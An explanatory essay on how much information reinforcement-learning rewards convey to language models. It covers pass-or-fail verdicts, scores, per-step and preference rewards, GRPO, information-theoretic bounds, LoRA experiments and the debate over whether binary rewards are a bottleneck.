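# How much information rewards carry to a language model: pass-or-fail verdicts, continuous scores, per-step rewards and preference labels

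## What happens when a response is graded, and how information is measured

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output, a grader gives it a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. Developers of large language models usually apply it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate curated example answers. Both of those stages show the model the text it should produce, while reinforcement learning gives it only rewards for text it has produced itself. If a grader of maths answers fails everything that lacks a box around the final number, the model never sees that rule and can learn it only from which of its attempts score higher. How much of a grader's standard a model can learn this way depends on the kind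 of reward, and researchers disagree about how much the limit matters.

### One problem and four responses

Suppose the problem is to add up the multiples of 3 between 1 and 100, and the correct answer is 1,683. The language model being trained, called the *policy*, assigns a probability to every possible next token, so sampling from it four times will normally give four different responses. Each complete response, including its reasoning, is a *rollout*. The *grader* assigns the reward. It can be a program that compares the final number with the known answer, a learned reward model, or another language model acting as judge.

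Say that rollout A counts 33 multiples, rewrites the sum as 3 × (1 + 2 + … + 33) and works it out correctly. Rollout B does the same, except that it justifies the rewriting with a false claim that happens not to affect the result. Rollout C is right until the last multiplication, where it swaps two digits. Rollout D counts 34 multiples, because it includes 102. Here is how four kinds of grading might treat them (the numbers are invented):

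| Rollout | Answer | Verdict | Continuous score | Per-step rewards | Preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,683 | 1 | 1.0 | 1, 1, 1 | better than B, C, D |
| B | 1,683 | 1 | 0.8 | 1, 0, 1 | better than C, D |
| C | 1,638 | 0 | 0.6 | 1, 1, 0 | better than D |
| D | 1,785 | 0 | 0.0 | 0, 1, 0 | better than none |

A *verdict* has two values, pass or fail, and covers the whole rollout, so it cannot distinguish A from B or C from D. A *continuous score* also covers the whole rollout but can take many values. *Per-step rewards*, also called process rewards, grade each reasoning step separately and so show where C went wrong. A *preference label* records which of two responses is better, but not by how much.

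Preference labels are usually turned into scores before they are used to train a policy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, in which people rank four to nine responses to a prompt and developers split the ranking into pairs (six pairs for four responses). A reward model then learns to give each response a score $r$ such that the probability of preferring A to B is $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. With scores of 1.0 and 0.8, that probability is about 0.55, only slightly better than chance. The policy then trains on the reward model's scores. Direct Preference Optimization skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs.

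### From reward to update

The aim of training is to raise the policy's expected reward. For a problem $x$, possible rollouts $y$ and a policy $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, that is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\, r(x,y).$$

The sum runs over every response the policy could give, which is far too many to evaluate. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and this identity turns the gradient of $J$ into an average over sampled rollouts:

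$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x) \,\right].$$

This is the policy gradient. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the direction to move the weights to make this exact rollout more likely, and the reward sets how far to move them. The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so a single reward for the whole rollout scales the gradient at every token, and A's opening words get the same weight as its decisive multiplication.

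With raw verdicts, the update would make A and B more likely and would not directly change C and D. Practitioners therefore subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward first. Wang and colleagues show that this does not change the expected update, as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled response. The probabilities of all responses always sum to 1, so the average of $b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is $b$ times the gradient of a constant, which is zero. A good baseline also makes individual updates much less noisy. The reward minus the baseline is the *advantage*, and it can be negative, so the update can also make bad rollouts less likely.

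The baseline has to come from somewhere. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm, trains a second network to estimate it, typically one of comparable size to the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same problem and scores each against the others:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

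For the four verdicts 1, 1, 0, 0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages of A, B, C and D are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The continuous scores have mean 0.6 and standard deviation 0.37, which gives advantages of +1.07, +0.53, 0 and −1.60. The update pushes C down as hard as D when it uses the verdicts, but with the scores it leaves C where it is and pushes B up half as hard as A.

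For per-step rewards, *DeepSeekMath* normalises all the step rewards in the group together and gives each token the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step onwards. The twelve step rewards in the table have mean 0.67 and standard deviation 0.47, so a correct step becomes +0.71 and a faulty one −1.41. In rollout C, the tokens of the three steps get weights of 0, −0.71 and −1.41. The bad multiplication gets the most negative weight, but the correct second step also gets a negative weight because its sum includes the error that follows it.

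The full GRPO objective also includes a clip, which limits how far a token's probability can move before the policy samples again, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Neither provides information about the grader. In the *DeepSeekMath* runs, which sampled 64 rollouts per question, the policy took a single update on each batch, so the new and old probabilities were still equal and the clip had no effect. After the update, the policy samples new rollouts and the loop starts again.

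### Entropy, mutual information, capacity and processing

To count bits, we must treat the grader's standard as unknown and assign a probability to each form it might take. Nobody has these probabilities for a real grader, so most of the figures in this debate are upper bounds and few are measurements. As a simple example, suppose the grader is either strict and fails correct answers that lack a box, or lenient and passes them.

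*Entropy* measures uncertainty. Oberhauser (2018), in *B8.4 Information Theory*, defines it for a quantity $X$ with a discrete set of values as

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x),$$

and motivates it as average surprise, since $-\log_2 p$ is large for improbable events. If strict and lenient are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, the information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If strict has probability 0.9, the entropy drops to 0.47 bits. For a quantity with $N$ possible values the entropy is at most $\log_2 N$, and it reaches that maximum only when all the values are equally likely.

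*Mutual information* is the amount by which observing one quantity reduces, on average, the uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y),$$

where $H(X|Y)$ is the entropy of $X$ that remains once $Y$ is known. Let $X$ be the standard, with even odds, and $Y$ the verdict on a correct answer without a box. A pass means lenient and a fail means strict, so nothing remains uncertain and the verdict carries 1 bit. Now let the policy put its answer in a box. The answer passes under both standards, and the verdict carries 0 bits about which one is in force. The grader and the format of the reward are the same in both cases. What differs is the rollout, so a policy's own behaviour partly determines how much it can find out.

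Graders also make mistakes. If this grader returns the wrong verdict 10% of the time, the odds after one verdict on an unboxed answer are 90 to 10. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the verdict has carried 0.53 bits.

*Channel capacity* is the most that a given channel can carry per use, over all the ways of distributing what goes in:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

If a verdict is wrong 10% of the time, the channel's capacity is 0.53 bits, which it reaches only when the two standards start out equally likely. When the odds are already 90 to 10, the same verdict carries only 0.21 bits. Engineers can transmit at close to capacity by choosing a code that suits the channel, but no one encodes a grader's standard this way, so training gets whatever information its rollouts happen to elicit.

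The *data processing inequality* covers what happens after the reward arrives. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

As Oberhauser puts it, post-processing cannot increase information. A score with four equally likely levels, each corresponding to a different standard, carries 2 bits. If the top two levels are converted to a pass and the bottom two to a fail, the verdict carries 1 bit, and no later calculation on it can recover the other bit.

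A policy-gradient update is a calculation of this kind. The policy generates the rollout, so given the training history so far, both the rollout and the gradient of its log-probability are independent of whatever is still unknown about the grader. Any new information about the grader must therefore enter through the advantage. *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and Thinking Machines, 2025) applies the inequality at this step and derives a ceiling of roughly one bit per rollout when the reward is a pass-or-fail verdict.

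### Values, information revealed and information that survives

People discussing the bits in a reward can easily confuse three quantities: the number of values the reward can take, the information it provides about the grader's standard, and the information that is retained in the update.

The grading format determines how many values a reward can take, which limits how much information it can carry. Two values allow at most 1 bit, and a whole-number score from 0 to 100 allows at most $\log_2 101$, about 6.7 bits. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord points out that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry up to 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

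The information a reward reveals about the standard is the mutual information between the two, given the rollout. This can be far below the ceiling. If a grader adds random decimals to its scores, the rewards take many more values and have more entropy, but they reveal nothing extra. When a policy is so weak that every rollout is certain to fail, the reward is predictable and reveals nothing.

The information that survives is the mutual information between the grader's standard and the update, so it depends on the algorithm as well as the reward. For example, the strict or lenient grader from earlier might make no errors this time, and all four rollouts in a GRPO group might give the correct answer without a box. Four verdicts can form 16 patterns, so the format allows up to 4 bits. Only two patterns are possible in this case, all pass or all fail, and seeing which one occurred would settle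 the grader's standard, so the rewards reveal 1 bit. But either way, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero. The update is the same under both standards, and 0 bits survive. A group with identical rewards, and therefore no update, is called a *silent group*.

If two of the four rollouts had used a box, a strict grader would have returned two passes and two fails, with advantages of +1 and −1, while a lenient one would still have produced a silent group. The update would then have differed between the two standards, preserving the whole bit. GRPO's normalisation can also discard information when a group is not silent. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 get the same advantages as two passes and two fails.

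Even information that survives into an update may do little to improve the model. In discussing ceilings, Ord also cautions that a model may not learn optimally from the information it receives.

### Rates, totals and the disagreement

All these quantities are rates per rollout or per group, so the total depends on the number of rollouts. According to Thinking Machines, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 rollouts per question. That comes to 5.3 million rollouts and, at one bit each, at most 5.3 million bits. A reward that carries little information per rollout can still provide a lot in total, but only if training generates many rollouts.

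The bits from several verdicts cannot simply be added, however, because later verdicts may partly repeat earlier ones. With the grader that errs 10% of the time, the first verdict on an unboxed answer carries 0.53 bits. That verdict moves the odds to 90 to 10, so a second, independently noisy verdict on the same answer adds only 0.21 bits, for a total of 0.74 rather than 1.06. With an error-free grader, the second verdict would add nothing. Multiplying rollouts by bits per rollout therefore gives an upper limit, and the true total is probably well below it when a run keeps returning to the same questions.

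A count of bits also doesn't measure how useful the bits are. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) points out that communications engineers try to maximize throughput for its own sake, whereas a learning agent gathers information only to earn more reward. Some bits are therefore much more useful to the agent than others, and some aren't worth the effort of acquiring.

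Much of the dispute over verdicts is about that difference. An essay from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that a single pass or fail after 10,000 tokens or more is a severe bottleneck, which probably limits models' breadth even where they become very good at the tasks they train on. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, replies that the few bits bear directly on success at the task, and that a well-pretrained model needs only a few.

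## The view that a pass-or-fail verdict is a narrow channel

People who regard pass-or-fail verdicts as a severe bottleneck compare reinforcement learning with pre-training by estimating how many bits each provides for the same amount of computing power. They multiply the number of samples by the number of bits per sample. Reinforcement learning produces few samples because its rollouts are long. Each verdict provably carries at most 1 bit, and usually far less when the policy nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds.

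### The one-bit bound

Here $X$ is the grader's standard, $y$ is one rollout, $r$ is the grader's verdict on it, and $g$ is the resulting update. The proof treats the policy's current weights as known and assumes only that, given those weights, the rollout is independent of the standard. This normally holds because the policy has no access to the standard except through its weights. The proof then derives the bound in four steps.

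1. Training computes the update from the rollout and the verdict alone, so the data processing inequality gives $I(g;X) \le I(y,r;X)$.
2. The information in the pair is the information in the rollout plus whatever the verdict adds to it: $I(y,r;X) = I(y;X) + I(r;X|y)$. By assumption, the first term is zero.
3. A verdict cannot carry more information than there was uncertainty about the verdict: $I(r;X|y) = H(r|y) - H(r|y,X) \le H(r|y)$.
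4. A quantity with two possible values has an entropy of at most $\log_2 2$, so $H(r|y) \le 1$.

The argument doesn't depend on the size of the model or the length of the rollout, so a verdict on a million tokens of work has the same upper limit on information as a verdict on one word. The term subtracted in step 3 is the grader's randomness, which is zero for a program that checks answers without error and positive for a judge that sometimes gives different verdicts on the same answer.

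### Groups of rollouts and whole runs

The four verdicts in a GRPO group of four could carry up to 4 bits, but the limit is lower when the problem has one correct answer and that answer is the only unknown. The four rollouts of the example problem gave three distinct answers: 1,683 (twice), 1,638 and 1,785. The two rollouts that agree must get the same verdict, and at most one of the three answers can pass. That leaves four possible patterns of verdicts, one for each answer passing and one in which all fail, so the group carries at most $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits.

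If only one answer is correct, the verdicts on $K$ rollouts with $M$ distinct answers carry at most $\log_2(M+1)$ bits, which is never more than $\log_2(K+1)$. This limit grows slowly, from about 4.1 bits for 16 rollouts to about 5 for 32. The actual amount can be much smaller. If 1,000 answers are equally plausible and the rollouts contain only three of them, the verdicts carry only 0.034 bits, because every rollout will almost certainly fail. If the grader could instead pass any combination of the $M$ answers, there would be $2^M$ possible patterns of verdicts, and the limit would be $M$ bits.

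For a whole run, number the rollouts from 1 to $N$ and add up what each verdict contributes given everything that came before it:

$$I(\theta_{\text{final}};X \mid \theta_{\text{start}}) \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{N} I(r_i;X \mid y_i, \text{history}_i) \;\le\; N.$$

The history contains the starting weights and all earlier rollouts and verdicts, so a verdict that only repeats an earlier one adds nothing to the sum. It includes the starting weights because pre-training may already have taught the model a lot about what graders want. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, counting one bit per rollout makes the right-hand side 5.3 million bits. The group limit lowers this to about 1.4 million bits about which answers were correct, because the run had 332,800 groups of 16 rollouts and each group could carry at most about 4.1 bits.

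*Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning* (Lu, 2025) gives a different limit of $\log_2 B$ bits per rollout, where $B$ is the batch size, and attributes it to Yingru Li. This is looser than one bit for any batch larger than two. The two limits need not conflict, because subtracting a group's mean mixes the other rollouts' verdicts into each advantage. In a group of four, a single rollout's advantage before scaling can take seven values, from −0.75 to 0.75, so on its own it can carry more than 1 bit. The extra information comes from the other three verdicts, and the four advantages together cannot carry more than the four verdicts.

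### Most verdicts carry much less than a bit

A verdict reaches the full bit only if a pass and a fail are equally likely. For a policy that passes a fraction $p$ of the time, the ceiling is the entropy of that outcome:

$$H(p) = p \log_2 \frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}.$$

At a pass rate of 1%, a pass carries $\log_2 100 = 6.64$ bits and a fail carries 0.0145 bits. Weighting each by how often it happens gives 0.066 + 0.014, or about 0.08 bits per verdict. The table gives the same calculation for other pass rates, next to the value of a supplied correct example.

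| Pass rate | Bits per verdict, at most | Verdicts needed per bit | Bits in a supplied correct example | Rollouts needed to find one, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 5% | 0.29 | 3.5 | 4.32 | 20 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 12 | 6.64 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 | 9.97 | 1,000 |

These are averages, and a single lucky verdict can carry far more than 1 bit. If a policy has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem and solves it, that pass carries about 20 bits and arguably warrants a much larger update than a routine success. But such passes are so rare that the average over all attempts is about 0.00002 bits.

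A pass-or-fail verdict has the same entropy at a 99% pass rate as at 1%. Toby Ord points out in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay that this matters for products that need reliability above 99%, since the developer has to keep training on tasks where each verdict is easy to predict. Even at a 50% pass rate, a verdict can provide less than one bit of new information, since it may only repeat what earlier verdicts established.

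A model may spend most of its training at low pass rates, where a verdict carries little information. A verdict carries more bits than a supplied example only when the pass rate is above 50%. Scaling laws suggest that each tenfold improvement in pass rate takes roughly the same amount of computing power, so a model that starts at 1 in 100,000 would spend four-fifths of its training below 10%, a range that fills only a tenth of the axis on an ordinary graph. An untrained model guessing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 would need about 300,000 guesses for a 95% chance of hitting the right one, whereas pre-training shows it the token immediately. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts this part of the argument and the count of bits per sample behind it, but regards the few bits in a verdict as nearly all signal.

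One experiment suggests that pass rates matter in practice. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models with groups of eight rollouts and tried to keep each group near four passes. When only one or two rollouts passed, they restarted the model partway through a successful one, which made success more likely. When six or seven passed, they restarted it partway through a failed one. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs, Qwen3-14B reached the ordinary method's best score after 170 training steps instead of 300, and in 66 hours instead of 133.

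Entropy probably explains only part of that gain. A verdict's entropy is 0.54 bits when one attempt in eight passes and 1 bit when four do, so moving a group from one pass to four less than doubles it. The restarts also reduced the number of silent groups, increased the number of pass-fail pairs to compare, and avoided the compute needed to generate the replayed part. Each of these could also have contributed to the gain, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

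### What a correct example is worth

The table's fourth column assumes that a person or a stronger model hands the policy a correct response. Suppose there are $N$ candidate responses that look equally good beforehand and a fraction $p$ of them are correct. Without knowing the standard, the example could be any of the $N$. Someone who knew the standard would have narrowed it to $pN$. The mutual information between the example and the standard is the difference between the two entropies:

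$$\log_2 N - \log_2 (pN) = \log_2\frac{1}{p}.$$

As a problem gets harder for the policy, a supplied example carries more information and a verdict carries less. At a pass rate of 0.1%, one example carries roughly as much information as 870 verdicts.

This advantage disappears if the policy has to find the example itself. At a 1% pass rate, it takes 100 rollouts on average to produce a correct response, which carries 6.64 bits. That comes to 0.066 bits per rollout, the first term of the entropy formula. A developer who trains the model to imitate only the successful rollouts therefore gets slightly fewer bits per rollout than one who uses every verdict, because the failures carry the remaining 0.014. On this account, the advantage of supervised fine-tuning comes from somebody else having already done the searching, not from imitation as a training method.

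A blog post, *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, illustrates the gap with small neural networks that had to memorise one number out of $N$. Networks that saw the number learned it in two episodes, whether $N$ was 10, 100 or 500. Networks that were told only whether each guess was right needed 19, 129 and 599 episodes. The post explains the difference as 1 bit per guess against $\log_2 N$ bits per example. For $N = 100$, that would predict a gap of less than sevenfold, but the measured gap was about 65-fold. The pass-rate calculation comes closer to the measured result, because it gives only 0.08 bits for a first guess among 100 numbers. At that rate, it takes about 80 guesses to get the 6.6 bits needed to identify the number.

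This is a clean demonstration of a case where the learner starts with no idea of the answer, but it is weak evidence about language models, which usually start reinforcement learning with a fair chance of success. The post's attempt to repeat the test on a language model failed, with only 3 of 120 runs converging.

### Bits per token in long tasks

Ord's contribution is to divide the information in a verdict by the length of the rollout. For pre-training, he starts from a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so each token carries at most about 16 bits. It carries about 11 bits for a model that has learned only how common each token is, and about 3 bits for a model late in pre-training, which can usually predict the next token.

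Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative cites published figures for DeepSeek-R1, which used about 12,000 tokens per problem from AIME, a mathematics competition, in its first version and about 23,000 in its May 2025 version. With one verdict per 10,000 tokens or more, reinforcement learning gains less than 0.0001 bits per token. Longer tasks reduce this further. In tests by the evaluation group METR, OpenAI's o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that it wrote around a million tokens for each, so a verdict on such a task would provide less than a millionth of a bit per token. He estimates that moving from pre-training to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

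The comparison may even understate reinforcement learning's disadvantage, since it assumes that every token takes the same computing resources. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* notes that generating a long response one token at a time takes far more resources than processing the same text once it exists.

Ord's estimate that a model learns 3 bits per token in pre-training is probably too high. Thinking Machines put the typical loss at around 1 bit per token, and part of that comes from text no model could predict, such as which of two equally good words a writer happened to choose. Ord checks his figure against GPT-4, which he takes to have about $10^{12}$ parameters and $10^{13}$ tokens of training data. He assumes roughly 30 bits of storage per parameter and gets 3 bits per token. However, Thinking Machines cite earlier research in which networks stored about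 2 bits per parameter, and with that figure the same check gives 0.2 bits per token. The gap between pre-training and pass-or-fail rewards would then be smaller but still large, at about 2,000-fold for a 10,000-token rollout and 200,000-fold for a million-token one.

Ord's best guess about why reinforcement learning works so well despite providing so little information is that the shortage limits how many tasks a model learns, but not how well it can learn each one. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another, and its Go program could not have played tic-tac-toe. Pre-training, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that no developer had in mind, and users of GPT-3 and GPT-4 kept finding abilities that the developers had not known about. Ord expects fewer such surprises as reinforcement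 learning takes up a larger share of training.

I would need a measurement of breadth to judge this, and the essay does not offer one.

Ord presents the idea as a hypothesis. Testing it would require comparing models that are equally skilled at their training tasks but had different proportions of pre-training and reinforcement learning.

### The LoRA experiments

If a run of reinforcement learning supplies few bits, a small change to the model should be able to hold them. Thinking Machines tested this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction to it:

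$$W' = W + \gamma BA.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a constant, $B$ is a tall, thin matrix with $r$ columns, and $A$ is a short, wide matrix with $r$ rows, where $r$ is the rank. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-1 correction has 8,192.

In the first experiments, the researchers trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH, with the correctness of the answer as the reward. They avoided Qwen models here because Qwen's pre-training included data that improves maths, which makes it harder to see what reinforcement learning adds. They also tried a range of learning rates for every setting, since the effect of a badly chosen rate can be mistaken for a lack of capacity. Even at rank 1, LoRA matched the peak accuracy of full fine-tuning, to within the noise of the runs.

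A larger experiment trained Qwen3-8B-base on DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 mostly harder problems, with responses limited to 8,192 tokens. With the best learning rate for each setting, the training curves for different ranks and for full fine-tuning were almost identical, and results on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 were similar. Both kinds of training also produced backtracking and self-checking in the models' reasoning.

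Thinking Machines had expected this from the one-bit bound. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, so it could supply at most 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 adapter had 3 million parameters. With the group limit of 5 bits per problem, the maximum falls to about 50,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained on 5.3 million rollouts, which supply at most 5.3 million bits. A low-rank adapter for a model of that size has more parameters than that, so Thinking Machines also predicts that LoRA could reproduce the training. In supervised fine-tuning, where every token carries information, low-rank adapters did fall behind after a number of steps that depended on their rank.

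These results are consistent with the bound but can't confirm it. At 2 bits per parameter, the rank-1 adapter could store 6 million bits, about 19 times the ceiling for the MATH run. If the policy had learned 10 bits from each rollout, the adapter could still have stored them all, and LoRA would presumably still have matched full fine-tuning. A match shows that whatever the model needed to learn fits in the adapter, but not how many bits the model learned.

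*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives a tighter limit by using a much smaller adapter. GRPO training on GSM8K raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 76% to 91% while adjusting only 13 parameters of 16 bits each. The run produced about 90,000 verdicts (7,500 problems, four rollouts each, three passes through the data), but all the resulting changes to the model had to fit in 208 bits. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 parameters reached only 83%.

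This result is evidence both for and against the bottleneck view. It supports the claim that reinforcement learning can work with very little information, but the verdicts could have carried more than 400 times the information this improvement required, so the width of the channel did not limit the model. Qwen may be a favourable case, because Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed more parameters for the same task, and they suggest that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems.

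Other experiments suggest that adapter size is a poor measure of bits. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with pass-or-fail rewards on maths. Across six benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 40.5% before training, 44.9% after full fine-tuning and 42.5% with rank-32 LoRA. Rank-1 adapters and other extreme reductions did clearly worse, which conflicts with the Thinking Machines result. But DoRA, a variant that trains the size and direction of each weight vector separately, beat full fine-tuning with 46.6%. PiSSA, which has the same shape and rank as ordinary LoRA but different starting values, collapsed to 0.2%.

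Capacity can't explain a difference of 42 points between two adapters of the same size. *Structure Over Scale* (Kazakov and Javat, 2026) reports another result it can't explain: under GRPO, LoRA was broadly stable at low ranks and then failed abruptly as the rank increased. An adapter's size limits how much it can store, but whether training finds good weights depends on the adapter's structure, its starting values and the learning rate. These factors also complicate any test of the theory based on whether richer rewards, such as per-step rewards, need larger adapters.

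### The size of the gradient and the scope of the bound

A pass-or-fail verdict on a single rollout supplies at most one bit, although a common objection is that the update must contain far more because it has billions of coordinates. The update does contain more, but only the advantage depends on the grader. A computer can work out the vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$ before the grader has seen the response. With raw verdicts and no baseline, the update is that vector after a pass and zero after a fail, so the verdict only determines which of the two is applied. The vector's coordinates describe which tokens the policy sampled and how its weights produced them.

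The bound limits how finely the verdicts can distinguish between possible standards, but it doesn't limit how much the resulting models can differ. If a model already has two well-developed ways of solving a problem, a one-bit verdict may shift probability from one to the other and alter thousands of tokens of behaviour.

The one-bit figure also depends on the reward having two values and arriving once per episode. If an algorithm sorts the advantage into $B$ levels, the same proof gives a limit of $\log_2 B$ bits. If the grader marks each of $T$ steps as right or wrong and training uses the marks separately, the limit is $T$ bits. Thinking Machines says that the one-bit limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods and is not a fundamental property of reinforcement learning.

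The independence assumption can also fail when a coding agent runs some of the grader's tests before it finishes, because the error messages become part of the rollout. $I(y;X)$ is then no longer zero, and the one-bit limit covers only what the final verdict adds to the messages. An ordinary policy gradient makes little direct use of these messages, because it trains the model on the tokens it wrote, not on those the environment returned. Thinking Machines suggest that model-based reinforcement learning, which also trains the agent to predict its observations, could extract more information from the same episode.

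## The view that a few well-aimed bits are enough

Reinforcement learning often improves language models quickly, although it should be slow if verdicts carry so little information. Beren Millidge described this puzzle in July 2026, in the essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*. A model that can barely do a task often learns to do it almost perfectly within a few hundred to a few thousand training steps. Strong gains sometimes appear within ten steps, whereas pre-training achieves almost nothing in that many.

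Counting in steps makes the puzzle look somewhat bigger than it is. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 512 rollouts per step, so ten steps supply up to 5,120 bits, or about 1,300 if exactly one attempt at each problem is correct. Still, a few pages of text supply that much in pre-training, at 1 bit per token.

### Bits about the right objective

Millidge answers that the bits from the two kinds of training concern different things. Next-token prediction trains a model to anticipate every word, though most words have little bearing on whether a response succeeds, while a verdict concerns only success. In terms of signal-to-noise ratio, Millidge considers a verdict's single bit all signal and most pre-training bits noise for any one task.

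At roughly 1 bit per token, a worked solution of 500 tokens contains about 500 bits. If the policy already passes 25% of the time, only $\log_2(1/0.25) = 2$ of those bits concern what makes the solution correct. The rest concern wording, layout and the choice among equally good methods. A verdict at that pass rate carries at most 0.81 bits, all of them about correctness. The solution therefore contains more useful information than the verdict, but a model that learns to imitate it must also learn the other 498 bits.

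Morris and colleagues had made much the same argument in February 2026, and they explain how the signal builds up. Habits that help a rollout pass are correlated with the reward, and other habits are not. Suppose half of the rollouts check their arithmetic, and these pass 60% of the time while the others pass 40% of the time. Each rollout counts as +1 if it checks and passes or does neither, and −1 otherwise. After 100 rollouts the total will be about 20, give or take 10. The same count for a habit that makes no difference, such as opening with "So", will be about 0, give or take 10. After 10,000 rollouts the totals will be about 2,000 and 0, each give or take 100, so the useful habit is easy to tell from the other.

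Millidge also suggests why the gains come so suddenly. Pre-training stalls once noise hides the remaining improvements. Reinforcement learning then raises the signal for one narrow task, so the model improves quickly on that task and hardly at all on others. Millidge compares this to lowering the learning rate late in pre-training, which reduces noise and also produces a sudden improvement, though that improvement is spread thinly across everything the model does.

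Millidge calls the whole essay speculative and the signal-to-noise account a hypothesis, and never measures a signal-to-noise ratio. A later part, which Millidge marks as even more speculative, uses the bias-variance trade-off to explain why training language models on out-of-date rollouts works so badly, although older game-playing agents could learn from them.

The evidence Millidge does give is that repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own successful responses works less well than reinforcement learning, even though fine-tuning computes a loss on every token. I think this is weaker than it looks. For one problem with pass rate $p$ and raw verdicts, the policy gradient is

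$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x) \mid y \text{ passes}\right].$$

The expectation on the right is exactly the update from fine-tuning on the policy's own correct responses. With fresh rollouts, this fine-tuning and the policy gradient therefore push the weights in the same direction on average, so the loss on every token can't be adding noise that the policy gradient lacks. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two methods on science questions and found that they behaved similarly. Where fine-tuning falls behind, the cause may be stale rollouts or the missing baseline.

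Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and tool use, using either GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards or supervised fine-tuning on examples from other sources. GRPO left the model's scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them. In a small digit-classification task, they could work out which correct labels were closest to the model's existing behaviour, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels did even less damage than reinforcement learning. This suggests that much of the noise Millidge describes comes from imitating examples unlike the model's own behaviour, and that supervised training can avoid it with well-chosen examples.

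### How far the policy has to move

Whether a few bits are enough depends on how much the policy has to change. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$, here in bits:

$$D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log_2 \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Suppose the policy passes a fraction $p$ of the time on some prompt. The smallest change that makes success certain removes every failing response and multiplies the probability of every passing one by $1/p$. The ratio inside the logarithm is then $1/p$ for every remaining response, so the policy moves by $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. At a pass rate of 25%, each correct response becomes four times as likely, a shift of 2 bits. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that no always-passing policy is closer, and also gives the cost of reaching a pass rate $\mu$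 short of certainty:

$$\mu \log_2 \frac{\mu}{p} + (1-\mu)\log_2\frac{1-\mu}{1-p}.$$

The last column below divides the shift to certainty by the most that one verdict can carry at the starting pass rate.

| Starting pass rate | Shift to 90% (bits) | Shift to certainty (bits) | Verdicts that could carry that many bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 3.3 | 7 |
| 1% | 5.5 | 6.6 | 82 |
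| 0.1% | 8.5 | 10.0 | 870 |
| 1 in a million | 17.5 | 19.9 | 930,000 |

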